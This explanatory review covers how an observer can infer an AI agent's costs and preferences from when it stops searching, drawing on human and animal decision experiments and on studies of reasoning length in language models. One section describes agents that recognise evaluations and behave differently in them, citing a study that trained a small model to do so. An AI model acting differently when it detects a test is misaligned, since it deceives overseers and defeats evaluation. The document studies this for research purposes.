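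Suppose each of A's searches costs one cent, takes two seconds and returns 1,000 tokens. A might care only about the money and value a cent at 0.04. It might care only about the time and value a second at 0.02, or only about the text, or about some mixture of the three. More logs of the same kind won't show which of these is true, because the fees, seconds and tokens rise together in fixed proportion.

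An experimenter can change the proportion by slowing down the search engine without changing its fee or its results. If A switches from stopping at a lead of two to stopping at a lead of one once each search takes six seconds, the four extra seconds must have added 0.019 to the cost of a search, or about 0.005 per second. The original two seconds therefore accounted for roughly a quarter of the 0.04. Varying the fee and the length of the results in the same way would give the other two parts of the cost.

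However, the agent has to notice the change. A language model has no clock, so a slower search engine doesn't change the model's input unless the harness adds the time to the text. If the harness doesn't, an agent that ignores delay may simply have no information about it. Changing the length of the results has a different drawback, because padding can make a document harder to read, which lowers the quality of the evidence as well as raising its cost.

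### Deadlines and rising costs

If each call sends the whole history back to the model, later calls use more tokens, so the sampling cost rises during the search. A rising cost lowers the threshold, and so does a deadline, even if the cost is constant.

Suppose one copy of agent A knows that the harness will allow only ten calls. It waits for a lead of two, as usual, for most of the search. If it hasn't reached that lead after nine calls, one side must be ahead by exactly one, and the agent's answer has a 70% chance of being right. A tenth document would change the lead to either two or zero, but the average chance of being right would still be 70%. Earlier documents were worth their cost partly because the agent could read more afterward. The tenth would be the last, so the agent avoids the 0.04 cost and answers.

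Another copy of A has no limit, but each call from the tenth onwards costs it 0.08. At that cost it is best to stop with a lead of one, so this copy also answers after nine calls. The two copies behave identically on every question, even though the sampling cost doubles for this copy and stays constant for the other.

Changing the call limit distinguishes the two copies. If the harness allows 20 calls, the copy that was responding to the limit will keep waiting for a lead of two after its ninth call, while the copy with the rising cost will still stop waiting for one at that point. The test works only if the agents know about the limit and believe it. It also needs many questions, because most searches end much earlier. If documents really are right 70% of the time, only about 3% reach a ninth call.

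Barendregt and colleagues derive the best evidence threshold for stopping when the reward changes partway through a decision, at a time the decision maker knows in advance. They hold the sampling cost constant so that any change in the threshold must come from the task. If a very high reward is about to fall, the best threshold drops to zero just before it does, so every answer comes while the reward is high. If a very low reward is about to rise, the best threshold is infinite until then, so the decision maker waits however strong the evidence is. Between these extremes, the threshold can rise and fall several times. An agent that searches for a long time might therefore be waiting for a better reward rather than being careful.

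### Easy questions and hopeless ones

A short search is ambiguous too, since an agent may stop early with either nearly worthless or nearly infallible evidence. Gonçalves proves that as evidence gets stronger, an optimal decision maker always becomes more accurate, but its average decision time first rises and then falls. With a cost of 0.04 per call, an optimal document agent makes one call if documents are right 60% of the time, an average of 3.45 at 70% and 2.44 at 90%, and one again at 99%.

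This affects comparisons between agents as well as between questions. In an extended version of the model, the decision maker can also choose how hard to work, and more able people find it easier to work hard. The more able person is always more accurate, and is faster on simple problems but slower on very complex ones. Gonçalves compares this to students who hand in an exam early, who may be doing very well or very badly. By the same logic, an AI model that searches longer than another on hard questions isn't necessarily the weaker of the two.

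The result depends on the agent recognising how good its evidence is. If the agent always waits for a lead of two, weaker documents can only make it search longer, from an average of 2.44 calls when documents are 90% accurate to 3.85 when they are 60% accurate. It will never give up early on a hopeless question.

When the observer knows the correct answers, they can use accuracy to distinguish easy questions from hopeless ones. When the observer doesn't, Gonçalves suggests paying a small bonus for choosing one of the options, whether or not it is right. The bonus changes behaviour more when the problem is harder, because the decision maker is less sure and so easier to sway. The document agent makes exactly one call both when documents are right 60% of the time and when they are right 99% of the time. A bonus of about 0.15 for answering "yes" is enough to make it skip the search and always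 answer "yes" with the 60% documents, but the bonus would have to reach 0.90 with the 99% documents. Like the price method, this works only if the agent takes the offer at face value.

### Unknown preferences between answers

So far, each agent's payoff from an answer has depended only on whether the answer is right. If the payoff can instead depend on which answer the agent gives and which answer is true, wrongly saying "yes" might be much worse for it than wrongly saying "no". The observer can then explain the same behavior in many more ways.

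In *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2023) consider an analyst who knows exactly what it costs a decision maker to acquire any kind of information, but doesn't know the payoffs. The analyst sees how often the decision maker chooses each option in each true state of the world. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that suitable payoffs can bring optimal behaviour as close as one likes to any pattern of choices that the decision maker could produce at finite cost. So in a single menu of options, a theory about information costs makes almost no prediction that finite data could contradict.

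The problem remains even if we exclude explanations in which the decision maker is indifferent and merely happens to choose as observed. If more information always costs more and the decision maker has enough freedom in what to learn, Lipnowski and Ravid show that some payoffs make the approximating pattern the only optimal one.

Changing the menu of options narrows the possible explanations. For a broad class of smooth cost functions, choices from the full menu often determine what the decision maker will do in every smaller menu. For example, an experimenter could let a search agent answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell", then remove "can't tell". The assumed information cost and the payoffs that explain the agent's behaviour with three options predict its behaviour with two. If the prediction fails, either the assumed cost is wrong or the agent values "yes" and "no" differently without the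 third option.

The tests in the previous section avoided part of this problem by comparing environments. This test compares menus, and the experimenter has to hold the agent's payoff from each remaining answer fixed.

### Reward shaping

So far the agent's payoffs have been a cost for each call and a reward or loss for the answer. But an agent could receive the same total on a different schedule.

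When the reward can take any form, stopping points don't identify even the sign of the sampling cost. For example, an agent might gain 0.06 from every call and then, when it answers, lose 0.10 for each call it has made. Each call lowers its total by 0.04, as it does for agent A. The loss it has built up partway through a search is the same whatever it does next, so it doesn't affect the decision. This agent therefore behaves just like A on every question, even though A loses from each call and this agent gains from it.

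Researchers call such a change reward shaping. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the general form. Let $r(s,a)$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, where the state includes everything the agent has read so far. Let $\beta$ be the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. Pick any bounded function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

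$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. In effect the agent collects $\Phi$ for the state it is leaving and pays $\Phi$ for the state it enters, and along any path the payments cancel except at the two ends. Kang's agents choose with some randomness and favour actions in proportion to the exponential of their value. For these agents, two rewards lead to the same behaviour if and only if they differ by a transfer of this kind.

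In 2002 the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar showed that if the analyst knows the payoff of one action in every state, they can infer all the other payoffs from behaviour. In the economist John Rust's study of bus maintenance, that action was replacing the engine, because the price of a new engine was known. For a search agent the natural choice is answering. The analyst would have to know what the agent gains or loses by answering after any number of calls, its discount factor, and what it expects the next document to contain, which is the belief on which A and B differed.

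Kang calls the assumption a normalisation, since it doesn't limit the behaviour that the model can explain. But it matters a great deal for finding out whether the agent likes searching, because an analyst who assumes that the payoff from answering doesn't depend on the number of calls will calculate a cost of 0.04 both for A and for the agent that enjoys every call.

An experiment that lets the agent leave without answering might tell them apart. A would still rather answer. An agent that gains from each call and incurs a loss only when it answers would search until the harness stopped it and then leave. The experiment fails if leaving triggers the same loss. Rawat and Rust note that observing behaviour over different planning horizons can also help to identify rewards. Letting the agent leave early works in a similar way, because it changes which future losses the agent must consider.

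### Agents that may not be rational

Most of these remedies assume that the agent optimises. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to find a planner and a reward that together produce it.

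There are far too many pairs that do. For any behaviour and any reward whatsoever, some planner turns one into the other. The proof takes a single line, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour regardless. Applied to an agent that stops at a lead of two, their construction gives several explanations:

- The agent weighs errors against calls and plans well, as A does.
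- It has no preferences at all, and its planner always produces this behaviour.
- It gets a reward for doing exactly what it does at each step, and it takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- It wants to be wrong and to waste calls, and its planner reliably picks the worst action for those aims.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the odd ones. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. An explanation in which the planner ignores its reward is among the simplest for any behaviour. Reversing both the aims and the planner gives an explanation almost exactly as simple as the original, because it only adds two minus signs. They also argue, less formally, that a sensible account of human biases and values would be much more complicated than any of these.

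More observation doesn't help, because the observer in this argument already knows the agent's behaviour completely. The result is therefore stronger than the earlier confusions, which a well-chosen price or deadline could resolve. For example, raising the penalty for errors would show whether the agent always stops at a lead of two. But if it then waited for a lead of three, one could describe that as a longer rule that the agent follows without caring about the outcome.

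An observer who only needs to predict when an agent will stop, in conditions like those already observed, can use any explanation that fits. The choice of explanation matters if the observer wants to satisfy the agent's preferences or know what it would do with better planning. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system acting on a wrongly inferred reward could incur at least half the greatest possible loss.

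Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People often agree about each other's aims and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond the behaviour they see. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. For an AI agent, a tester might assume that it plans in the same way on different tasks. They could then study its mistakes on tasks where they know its goal, and use what they learn to interpret its searches on other tasks. If the agent planned differently on those tasks, the inferred costs would be wrong.

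A milder assumption is that the agent improves with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches a learner that starts out making poor choices. They consider learners whose average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks to zero over time, and learners whose behaviour approaches a noisy form of optimal choice. They can guarantee that a method will work in some of these settings, and they prove that no such guarantee is possible in others. The observer therefore doesn't always need to assume perfect rationality, but does need to know something about how the agent's choices relate to its reward.

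### Predicting behaviour in new settings

Even if an observer knows that an agent optimises and what it wants, the agent's behaviour in familiar conditions may not be enough to predict its choices in new ones. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*.

Bellot and colleagues give the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments for a disease. Blood pressure is related to the outcome, as are other factors that nobody records. The system has learned exactly what happens to patients under each treatment. A hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The researchers construct two models of the disease that agree on everything the system has seen. The first treatment is better for the new patients under one model and the second is better under the other, but the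 system's record is the same whichever model it has learned.

In an example from Bellot and colleagues, the advantage a system assigns to the second treatment could be anywhere from −1 to 1 before anyone observes its behaviour. Observations narrow the range to between −0.4 and 0.8. That range still includes zero, so the system might choose either treatment. If the system's beliefs match the observed frequencies only approximately, the range widens to between −0.55 and 0.88. If the system's only information is that something about its environment has changed, its past behaviour puts no limit on what it might do.

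The same problem could arise with a search agent. Suppose dated documents in an archive are right more often than undated ones, and the agent gives them more weight. If the operator then stamps a date on every file, the agent might trust them all and stop early, or it might recognise that a date no longer indicates reliability. We can't tell which it will do from its logs on the old archive, even if we can identify its costs perfectly from them.

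The direct remedy is to change parts of the agent's environment and observe how it behaves. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing a competent agent in several environments, where the experimenter has set different variables, gives tighter bounds than observing it in one. Knowing which factors cause which can also tighten the bounds. *Math for AI safety* describes a general technique for inferring an agent's model of the world from its behavior as an experimenter changes one part of its environment at a time. The technique requires the experimenter to know the agent's utility.

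That requirement is a serious constraint for anyone who starts from stopping points. The main bounds of Bellot and colleagues also assume that the observer can see the agent's utility in the data. They consider an agent that has learned to pursue something only correlated with the measured outcome. If the agent counts a patient as healthy in at least 90% of the cases that are healthy by the measure, the range in the medical example is −0.64 to 0.82. If nothing is known about how the agent's goal relates to the measured outcome, the range goes back to −1 to 1.

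### Agents that recognise a test

Experiments can supply the missing environments only if the agent behaves in them as it would elsewhere. Suppose an agent waits for a lead of three whenever the prompt looks like an evaluation, and a lead of one in ordinary use. If its documents are right 70% of the time and it knows this, its test logs imply that an error is as bad for it as making between 36 and 73 calls, while its logs from ordinary use imply between 5 and 17. A tester who saw only the evaluation would greatly overestimate how much the agent loses by being wrong in ordinary use.

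Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a problem of identification. If an agent can respond to any sign that it is under evaluation, a finite set of tests can only place it in a group of agents that all pass, some of which would behave differently outside the tests. To show that such agents are possible, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply fully when the prompt contained an explicit sign of evaluation. The model complied less reliably when the prompt conveyed the same purpose only indirectly. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce this behaviour, but does not show how common it is.

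An agent may behave differently in tests because it is strategically pursuing another aim there or because it picked up quirks of the test format during training, and the two cases look the same within the tests.

This problem especially affects the experiments that separate beliefs from costs. Few ordinary users announce a price for each search, slow down the search engine or pay a bonus for answering "yes", so an agent could easily take any of these as a sign of a test. To avoid such obvious signs, an operator could compare the agent's stopping points before and after a change that happens in normal service, such as a real change in fees or a slow day for the search engine. The operator would then have to check that the questions didn't change at the same time. Santos-Grueiro argues that tests of behaviour alone cannot in general remove the ambiguity, and that doing so would take evidence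 from the model's structure or internal workings.

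## Experiments that estimated the cost of evidence in people and animals

Many of the ambiguities described so far disappear if the observer designs the task, because they can choose how reliable the evidence is, set the reward for a right answer and repeat the task thousands of times. Researchers have used such tasks to estimate the cost to people and monkeys of continuing to gather evidence.

### From accuracy to a cost per second

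In *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making* (2012), Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues analysed data from two earlier experiments that used the moving-dots task. In this task, some dots on a screen drift together to the left or right while the rest jump about at random, and the participant answers by looking at one of two targets. The share of dots drifting together varied unpredictably from 0 to 51.2%. The data included 2,615 trials from one monkey, 3,534 from another and about 560 from each of six people.

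Drugowitsch and colleagues wanted to find the cost of watching for one more moment, a cost that could change during a trial. They first fitted a drift-diffusion model whose threshold could rise or fall over time. The drift was proportional to the share of dots moving together, but the threshold was the same for every difficulty because the participants didn't know in advance how hard a trial would be.

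They then used accuracy to estimate how confident the participants were when they answered. If 80% of the answers at a certain moment are right, the method assumes that a participant who answers at that moment is 80% sure. This assumption is correct for someone who uses the evidence well and knows how common each difficulty is, but not for someone who is overconfident.

The cost follows from the fact that, for an optimal decision maker at the threshold, answering now and watching a little longer are worth the same:

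$$U(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(g',\,t+\delta t)\big] - c(t)\,\delta t - \rho\,\delta t$$

Here $g$ is the participant's confidence at time $t$, and $U(g)$ is the value of answering now, allowing for the wait until the next trial. $V$ is the value of the participant's position a moment later, when confidence has moved to $g'$. The last two terms account for the cost of watching, $c(t)$, and the average reward per second, $\rho$, because watching longer postpones the next trial and its reward.

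If $V$ is known for the next moment, the equation gives the cost at the current one. Drugowitsch and colleagues start at the latest decision time in the data, where they assume that the participant would always answer, so $V$ is the value of answering. They step back five milliseconds, solve for the cost, use it to find $V$ at that moment, and repeat. Dynamic programming normally takes the same backward steps to find the best threshold from known costs. The reward rate $\rho$ is also unknown, so they guess it and adjust the guess until the results are consistent.

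When tested on 6,000 simulated trials from decision makers with known costs, the method recovered constant, steadily rising and accelerating costs, except in the first 100 milliseconds of a decision.

In the real data, the cost changed over the course of a decision. It stayed roughly level for about 400 milliseconds in one monkey and 650 in the other, then rose steeply. For the six people combined, it was flat for about 200 milliseconds, dipped slightly below zero for another 150, and then rose in almost a straight line. The human rise was about a fifth as steep as the first monkey's and half as steep as the second's.

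The participants' late answers were less accurate than their early ones, which can happen even at a constant cost. When easy and hard trials are mixed, the best threshold falls over time, as it did for the agent with twenty evenly split documents. The estimated cost rises because the participants' thresholds fell faster than a constant cost could explain.

The calculation assumes that each threshold was the best one for some cost, so any mistake in setting the threshold becomes part of the estimated cost. This may explain why the estimate dips below zero. A small error in the model or in people's thresholds seems more likely than people briefly enjoying watching the dots, which is what a negative cost would literally mean.

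The payoffs were also partly unknown. The monkeys got a drink for each right answer, but how much they disliked being wrong is unknown, and the people earned the same money however well they did. Drugowitsch and colleagues valued a right answer at 1 and tried penalties of 0, 1 and 2 for a wrong one. The estimated cost of evidence had much the same shape with all three penalties, so its shape is more trustworthy than its height.

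There is also evidence of a cost that doesn't depend on the model. The experimenters held back each monkey's drink until a minimum time had passed, so answering before then brought neither the drink nor the next trial any sooner. Watching longer would have improved accuracy, and the only drawback was the effort of watching. Yet one monkey made 51% of its decisions before the minimum time and the other made 92%.

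The minimum time differed between the two monkeys, and in each the cost began to rise at around that time. Drugowitsch and colleagues suggest that the animals may have been adjusting their attention to the schedule. If so, the cost of watching depended partly on the task, and the same animal might have shown a different cost on a different schedule.

### Recovering the threshold from decision times

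In *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) raised the cost of time during an experiment and measured how the threshold changed. Four people did the dots task, gaining a point for each right answer and losing one for each wrong answer. They were told to earn as many points per minute as they could. After ten sessions, the experimenters secretly added a deadline to half of the trials. If a participant hadn't answered by then, the trial ended, just as it did when they blinked or looked away.

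Kira and colleagues chose deadlines that would have cancelled about 10% of trials if the participants had carried on as before. But the participants sped up, and the deadlines cancelled only 1.4% to 4.3% of each person's trials.

To find each person's threshold, Kira and colleagues didn't assume that it was flat or followed any particular curve. They relied on the fact that, for a given drift, the threshold determines how many decisions happen at each moment. Their procedure starts with no evidence for either answer and repeats two operations every half a millisecond:

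- *Propagate.* Calculate how the accumulated evidence spreads out over the next half-millisecond, separately for each share of dots moving together.
- *Match.* Set the threshold at the height where the share of trials crossing it equals the share of decisions that the participant made at that moment. Drop those trials and carry the others forward.

The same procedure works on the document example. Suppose an observer knows that documents are right 70% of the time and how many calls each search took, but can't see which answer each document favoured. After one document the lead is always one, so if no search ends there, the threshold must be higher than one. After two documents the lead is two in 58% of searches and zero in the rest. If 58% of searches end then, the threshold is two. The remaining searches all have a lead of one after the third document, so if they all end there, the threshold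 has dropped to one.

Kira and colleagues didn't know the drift in advance, so they estimated it by trying many combinations of evidence quality, the mean time taken up by seeing and moving, and the spread of that time. They worked out the threshold for each combination and kept the combination that best predicted the participant's choices and response times. On simulated data, the procedure recovered flat, falling and wavy thresholds.

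All four people lowered their thresholds after the deadlines began. On trials without a deadline, they answered 34% faster on average when the dots had no overall direction, and about 9% faster when the direction was clearest. The lower thresholds accounted for almost all of the speedup. Accuracy fell only slightly, since much of the time saved came from trials on which they had been close to guessing. Three of the four had sped up by the end of the first session with deadlines, after only 9 to 12 cancellations.

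When the experimenters removed the deadlines, three of the participants slowed down again, but the thresholds didn't quite return to their original levels. The first and last phases had the same task and payoffs, yet an observer would infer a higher cost of time from the last. A stopping rule can therefore reflect conditions that no longer apply.

The four participants' thresholds also had different shapes. When stretched or shrunk, a person's threshold from the first phase generally predicted their behaviour under the deadlines better than the other participants' thresholds did. Kira and colleagues call this result preliminary because there were only four participants.

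They also calculated the best possible threshold for each person. These were similar for all four people. The thresholds people actually used differed more, but still earned them about 99% of the maximum points per minute on average. Thresholds of quite different shapes can therefore be almost equally good, which makes it hard to infer costs from them. The method of Drugowitsch and colleagues would treat every bump in a person's threshold as a bump in the cost of time, even if it lost that person almost no points.

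### Cost and noise in the beads task

An AI agent's tool calls produce evidence in separate pieces. The closest laboratory equivalent is the beads task, which uses two jars with different mixes of coloured beads, such as one with 80% red beads and one with 80% blue. People draw beads from one hidden jar until they are ready to say which jar it is.

Averbeck (2015), in *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks*, gives a general equation for the value of an action, which adds its immediate reward, any cost to sample and the expected value of what follows. Drawing a bead brings no immediate reward, so its value is

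$$Q(\text{draw}) = -c + \sum_j p(j)\,V(j)$$

where $c$ is the cost of a draw, $p(j)$ is the probability that the draw leads to position $j$, and $V(j)$ is the value of being in that position. The value of naming a jar depends on how likely it is to be the right one.

An ideal decision maker would always take the action with the highest value. Since people don't, a common version of the model makes the probability of each action

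$$P(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/T}}$$

where $T$ is the amount of noise. If $T$ is close to zero, the person almost always takes the best action. If $T$ is very large, they choose almost at random.

In *Reflection impulsivity in binge drinking*, Banca, Lange and colleagues (2015) estimated a cost per bead and a noise level for each of 30 binge drinkers and 30 other volunteers. The binge drinkers drew fewer beads, but the groups didn't differ on a similar task in which people opened boxes to find out which of two colours was more common. A tendency to stop early on one task may therefore not carry over to a similar one.

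Either parameter can explain why someone stops early, since each bead may be costly to them or they may have meant to go on and stopped by accident. In the document example, an agent that loses 0.04 per call and answers at a lead of two makes 3.45 calls on average. Another agent loses only 0.02 per call and aims for a lead of three, which would take 6.41 calls on average if it never stopped by accident. But whenever it is short of that lead, there is a 20% chance that it stops anyway and gives whichever answer is ahead, or guesses if neither is. As a result, it also makes about 3.45 calls on average. An observer who knew only the average and ignored noise would think that calls cost both agents about the same.

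With more detailed records, an observer could tell the two agents apart. The noisy agent is right 79% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the other agent. It reaches a lead of three in only 40% of its searches, and in 11% it stops with the documents evenly split, which the other agent never does. If the noise follows the formula above, the difference is harder to see, because the noisy agent mostly makes the wrong choice between stopping and continuing when the two are almost equally good.

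Separating cost from noise in this way requires many decisions, but each person saw only three sequences of beads in the main version of Banca and colleagues' task. The researchers therefore assumed that everyone's costs came from one common distribution and everyone's noise levels from another. This makes estimates possible, but each person's estimates then depend partly on the other participants' decisions.

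### Charging for beads

When an experimenter charges for each bead, part of the bead's cost is known. Lu, Yi and Zhang (2019), in *Autistic traits influence the strategic diversity of information sampling*, charged 104 adults 0, 0.1 or 0.4 points per bead and let them draw at most 20. A right answer earned 10 points minus the charges, a wrong answer earned nothing, and participants received money for their points at the end. One jar held mostly pink beads and the other mostly blue, in a ratio of either 60:40 or 80:20.

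Lu and colleagues compared the number of beads people drew with the number that would earn the most on average. These payoffs give the following best numbers:

| Charge per bead | Best number, 60:40 jars | Best number, 80:20 jars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 19 or 20 | 19 or 20 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 3 |

Stopping early whenever the first beads agreed could do better than drawing any fixed number. When each bead gives weaker evidence, it is best to draw more beads if they are cheap and fewer if they are expensive.

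By this measure, the participants' choices were worth an average of 94% of the maximum. They drew too few beads when drawing was free or cheap and too many when it was expensive.

Even when people earn this much, the inferred cost can be far off. If someone draws seven beads from the 60:40 jars at a charge of 0.1 per bead and five at a charge of 0.4, they earn 98% of the maximum in the first case and 95% in the second. But drawing seven beads is best only if each costs between 0.14 and 0.18, and drawing five is best only if each costs between 0.18 and 0.24. An observer who subtracted the charges from these inferred costs to find the person's own cost of drawing would get a positive number in the first case and a negative one in the second, as if the same person disliked drawing beads at the low charge and enjoyed it at the high one.

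A hidden cost of effort can explain why people draw too few beads, but not why they draw too many. They may draw too many because they respond to only part of the price of each bead. Noise could also contribute, since someone who should draw one bead has far more room to draw too many than too few. Both possibilities are a problem for inferring costs by adding a price to each call, because people apparently don't give the price quite its full weight, even when they pay it out of real earnings.

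Lu and colleagues also asked how people decided when to stop. The model that fitted best has two stages. The person first considers stopping because of the cost. If they decide to continue, they sometimes have second thoughts and consider stopping because of the evidence. This version was the best fit for half of the participants, and it also predicted that the times people took over each draw would form two clusters, one fast and one slow. (People with more autistic traits were more consistent in considering cost first.)

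Neither stage compares the value of another bead with its cost. If people decide this way, they can earn close to the maximum without making that comparison. An observer could still infer a cost that fitted their behaviour, but it might not predict what they would do if the payoffs changed.

### A cost that grows with each draw

In *Increased decision thresholds enhance information gathering performance in juvenile Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder (OCD)*, Hauser, Moutoussis and colleagues (2017) estimated a cost that could change from one draw to the next. They compared 16 young people who had OCD with 16 who didn't. Each saw 25 covered cards and turned over as many as they liked before saying which of two colours was more common.

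In ten games, a right answer won 100 points however many cards the player turned over. In another ten, a right answer won 250 points minus 10 for each card turned over. A wrong answer always lost 100 points. The young people with OCD turned over more cards than the comparison group, averaging 18.1 against 12.9 when the prize was fixed and 8.8 against 6.8 when it shrank with each card. They also won more points in total, 1,929 against 1,406.

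In the free games, a player who cared only about points would keep gathering evidence until the majority was certain. Players also couldn't finish the session sooner by deciding quickly, because Hauser and colleagues adjusted the pause after each game to make up the difference. To explain why people stopped early, the model therefore has to include a cost that comes from the players themselves.

In the best-fitting model, the cost per card rose along an S-shaped curve from a low level to a higher one. In the free games, the midpoint of the rise came at about the 16th card for the comparison group and the 22nd for the group with OCD. Under this model, the young people with OCD searched for longer because they became impatient later.

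Hauser and colleagues note that these costs have meaning only relative to the payoffs. When they added a parameter for how much a wrong answer mattered to each person, the model's predictions didn't improve, as one would expect if behaviour mainly reveals the ratio of the two costs. The participants received the same vouchers however many points they won, so it's unclear what a point was worth to them.

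The cost curve also depends on what the model assumes about the players' beliefs and their response to the charge. Players were asked which colour was in the majority among the 25 cards, but the best-fitting model assumes they were judging which colour the process producing the cards tended to favour. Adding the ten-point charge as a separate cost made the fit worse, which suggests that players didn't take it into account accurately.

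### Making the evidence visible

In the dots task, researchers can't see the evidence a person has accumulated, so they have to infer the threshold from many trials. *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules* (Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues, 2026; a preprint reviewed by the journal *eLife*) describes an experiment that showed the accumulated evidence on the screen. Participants watched a pigeon wander between two piles of seeds and pressed a key to predict which pile it would reach. The pigeon's distance from the centre was the accumulated evidence, so its position when they pressed the key showed the threshold on that trial.

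The pigeon kept moving while the person pressed the key. To correct for this, the researchers estimated each person's delay, typically one or two of the pigeon's steps, and used the pigeon's position before the delay.

The experiment had three groups of 60 people. Each block of trials allowed 600 steps in total, so waiting longer for one pigeon left fewer steps for the others. In the first group, a right answer always earned one coin and the penalty for a wrong one changed between blocks. When the penalty rose from nothing to four coins, the threshold rose by a median of 0.08 of the distance from the centre to the edge of the screen.

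When the penalty changed from four coins to 30 lost steps, people's thresholds didn't change consistently. Simulations had predicted this, because almost any threshold earned about the same when the penalty was lost steps. An observer could therefore learn very little about costs from people's thresholds in that block. People with a high threshold in one block tended to have a high one in the next, so the differences between people weren't just noise.

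Kalburge and colleagues also varied the quality of the evidence. When the quality changed between blocks, people adjusted their thresholds in the direction that earned more. When it changed randomly between trials, they used about the same threshold for strong and weak evidence, and the threshold hardly fell during a trial. Thresholds did fall in the dots experiments, which also mixed easy and hard trials. Mixing difficulties is therefore not enough to make people lower their thresholds over time, even though lowering them would often be best.

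The third group saw the quality of the evidence change partway through each trial, at a predictable time. Under the theory of Barendregt and colleagues, the best threshold should change too. People tended to move theirs in the direction that would earn more, but the relationship was weak, with correlations of 0.34 when the evidence became stronger and 0.26 when it became weaker.

In the assessment published with the preprint, *eLife* judged the methods and analyses convincing but asked for a deeper comparison with an ideal observer, a decision maker that makes the best possible use of the same information. The preprint mainly compares people with simulated players that keep to a fixed threshold. People did well by that standard, but a more flexible rule might earn more, and a comparison with an ideal observer would show how much more.

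### Preferences from response times alone

Researchers can also use response times to find out what people want. *Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) starts from the idea that people take longer to choose between options they like about equally. Someone who hesitates between $25 today and $40 in two weeks probably doesn't strongly prefer either.

Two response times can show which option the person prefers, even though one can't. Suppose the later payment goes up to $50. Someone who already preferred to wait should answer faster because the choice is now easier, while someone who preferred the money today should slow down because it is now harder. An observer can therefore tell a patient person from an impatient one without seeing their choices.

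Konovalov and Krajbich tested whether response times alone could reveal people's preferences in choices about risky bets, delayed payments and sharing money with a stranger. They fitted a drift-diffusion model in which the drift depends on how much more the person values one option than the other. Since they ignored the choices, they calculated how likely each response time was regardless of which option the person chose. In all three areas, the rankings of people's preferences from response times agreed significantly with the rankings from choices.

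The method assumes that each person keeps the same threshold throughout. It infers preferences from which questions a person answers more slowly than others, so a cautious person who is slow on every question doesn't look undecided. But if the person is more cautious on some questions, perhaps because more money is at stake, the extra caution will look like a weaker preference.

Drugowitsch and colleagues controlled the strength of the evidence and used response times to estimate the threshold and the cost of time. Konovalov and Krajbich instead assumed a constant threshold and used response times to estimate how strongly people preferred one option. An observer who knows neither the agent's threshold nor how strong it finds the evidence can't tell from response times alone why some answers are slow.

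### What the experimenters knew

The experimenters knew how good the evidence was because they controlled it. They set the share of dots moving together, and they told people the proportions of beads in the jars. Someone watching an AI agent search the web would have to estimate how reliable each page is and whether the pages are independent, since ten pages that copy the same press release may contain no more evidence than one.

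The experimenters also knew the payoffs in points or coins. They couldn't always tell from these how much an error mattered to the participant, which is why Drugowitsch and colleagues had to try several penalties. The observer of an AI agent often doesn't even know the official payoffs, because the training reward is secret and the user rarely says how bad a wrong answer would be.

Finally, participants in the dots experiments made hundreds or thousands of similar decisions and found out each time whether they were right. The many decisions gave the researchers enough data to measure accuracy at each moment. Practice with feedback also gave participants a chance to learn a good threshold, which makes it more reasonable to assume they were close to optimal. Kira and colleagues trained people until their scores were stable before collecting the data they analysed.

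A tester who can run an AI agent at will can also collect thousands of searches. But someone with only the logs of ordinary use sees a different question each time, often with different tools and a different budget. To measure the agent's accuracy when it stops after five calls, they have to group searches that may have little in common, and they need to know the right answers.

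## Measurements of whether reasoning length works as a response time

The experiments with people and monkeys timed decisions in seconds. An observer of a language model can also measure seconds, or count the tokens it writes before answering or the tool calls it makes. Tokens matter most for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and can write thousands of tokens on a question without calling a tool.

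A measure can stand in for human response time only if it grows when the evidence is weak or the model responds cautiously, and stays fairly constant otherwise. Researchers have mostly tested this with token counts.

### What a model can register

A model's response time in seconds is a poor measure of its reasoning because it depends heavily on the hardware and on how busy the server is. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the neuroscientist Andrea de Varda and colleagues counted tokens for this reason when they compared reasoning models with people. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) repeated a human reaction-time experiment with GPT-4o-mini and concluded that the model's times were not reliable evidence about its reasoning.

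A model has no clock, but its input for each new token includes the text it has written and the results of its calls. It can therefore take account of tokens and calls more easily than seconds.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot conversations and asked which reply took longer to generate. Given only the text, the models were right 67% to 92% of the time, mostly by picking the longer reply. The researchers then added false timestamps, which made the longer reply appear to have taken less time, and gave the token counts as well. The two reasoning models followed the timestamps in at least 94% of cases, while the two smallest models did so in 13% and 16%. The models were judging written records, so the results show that models can reason about time, but they don't show that a model notices how long it has taken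 itself.

Wang and colleagues also found that models wrote shorter answers, with little loss of accuracy, when the user claimed to be in a hurry. One sentence in a prompt can therefore change how many tokens a model writes before it stops.

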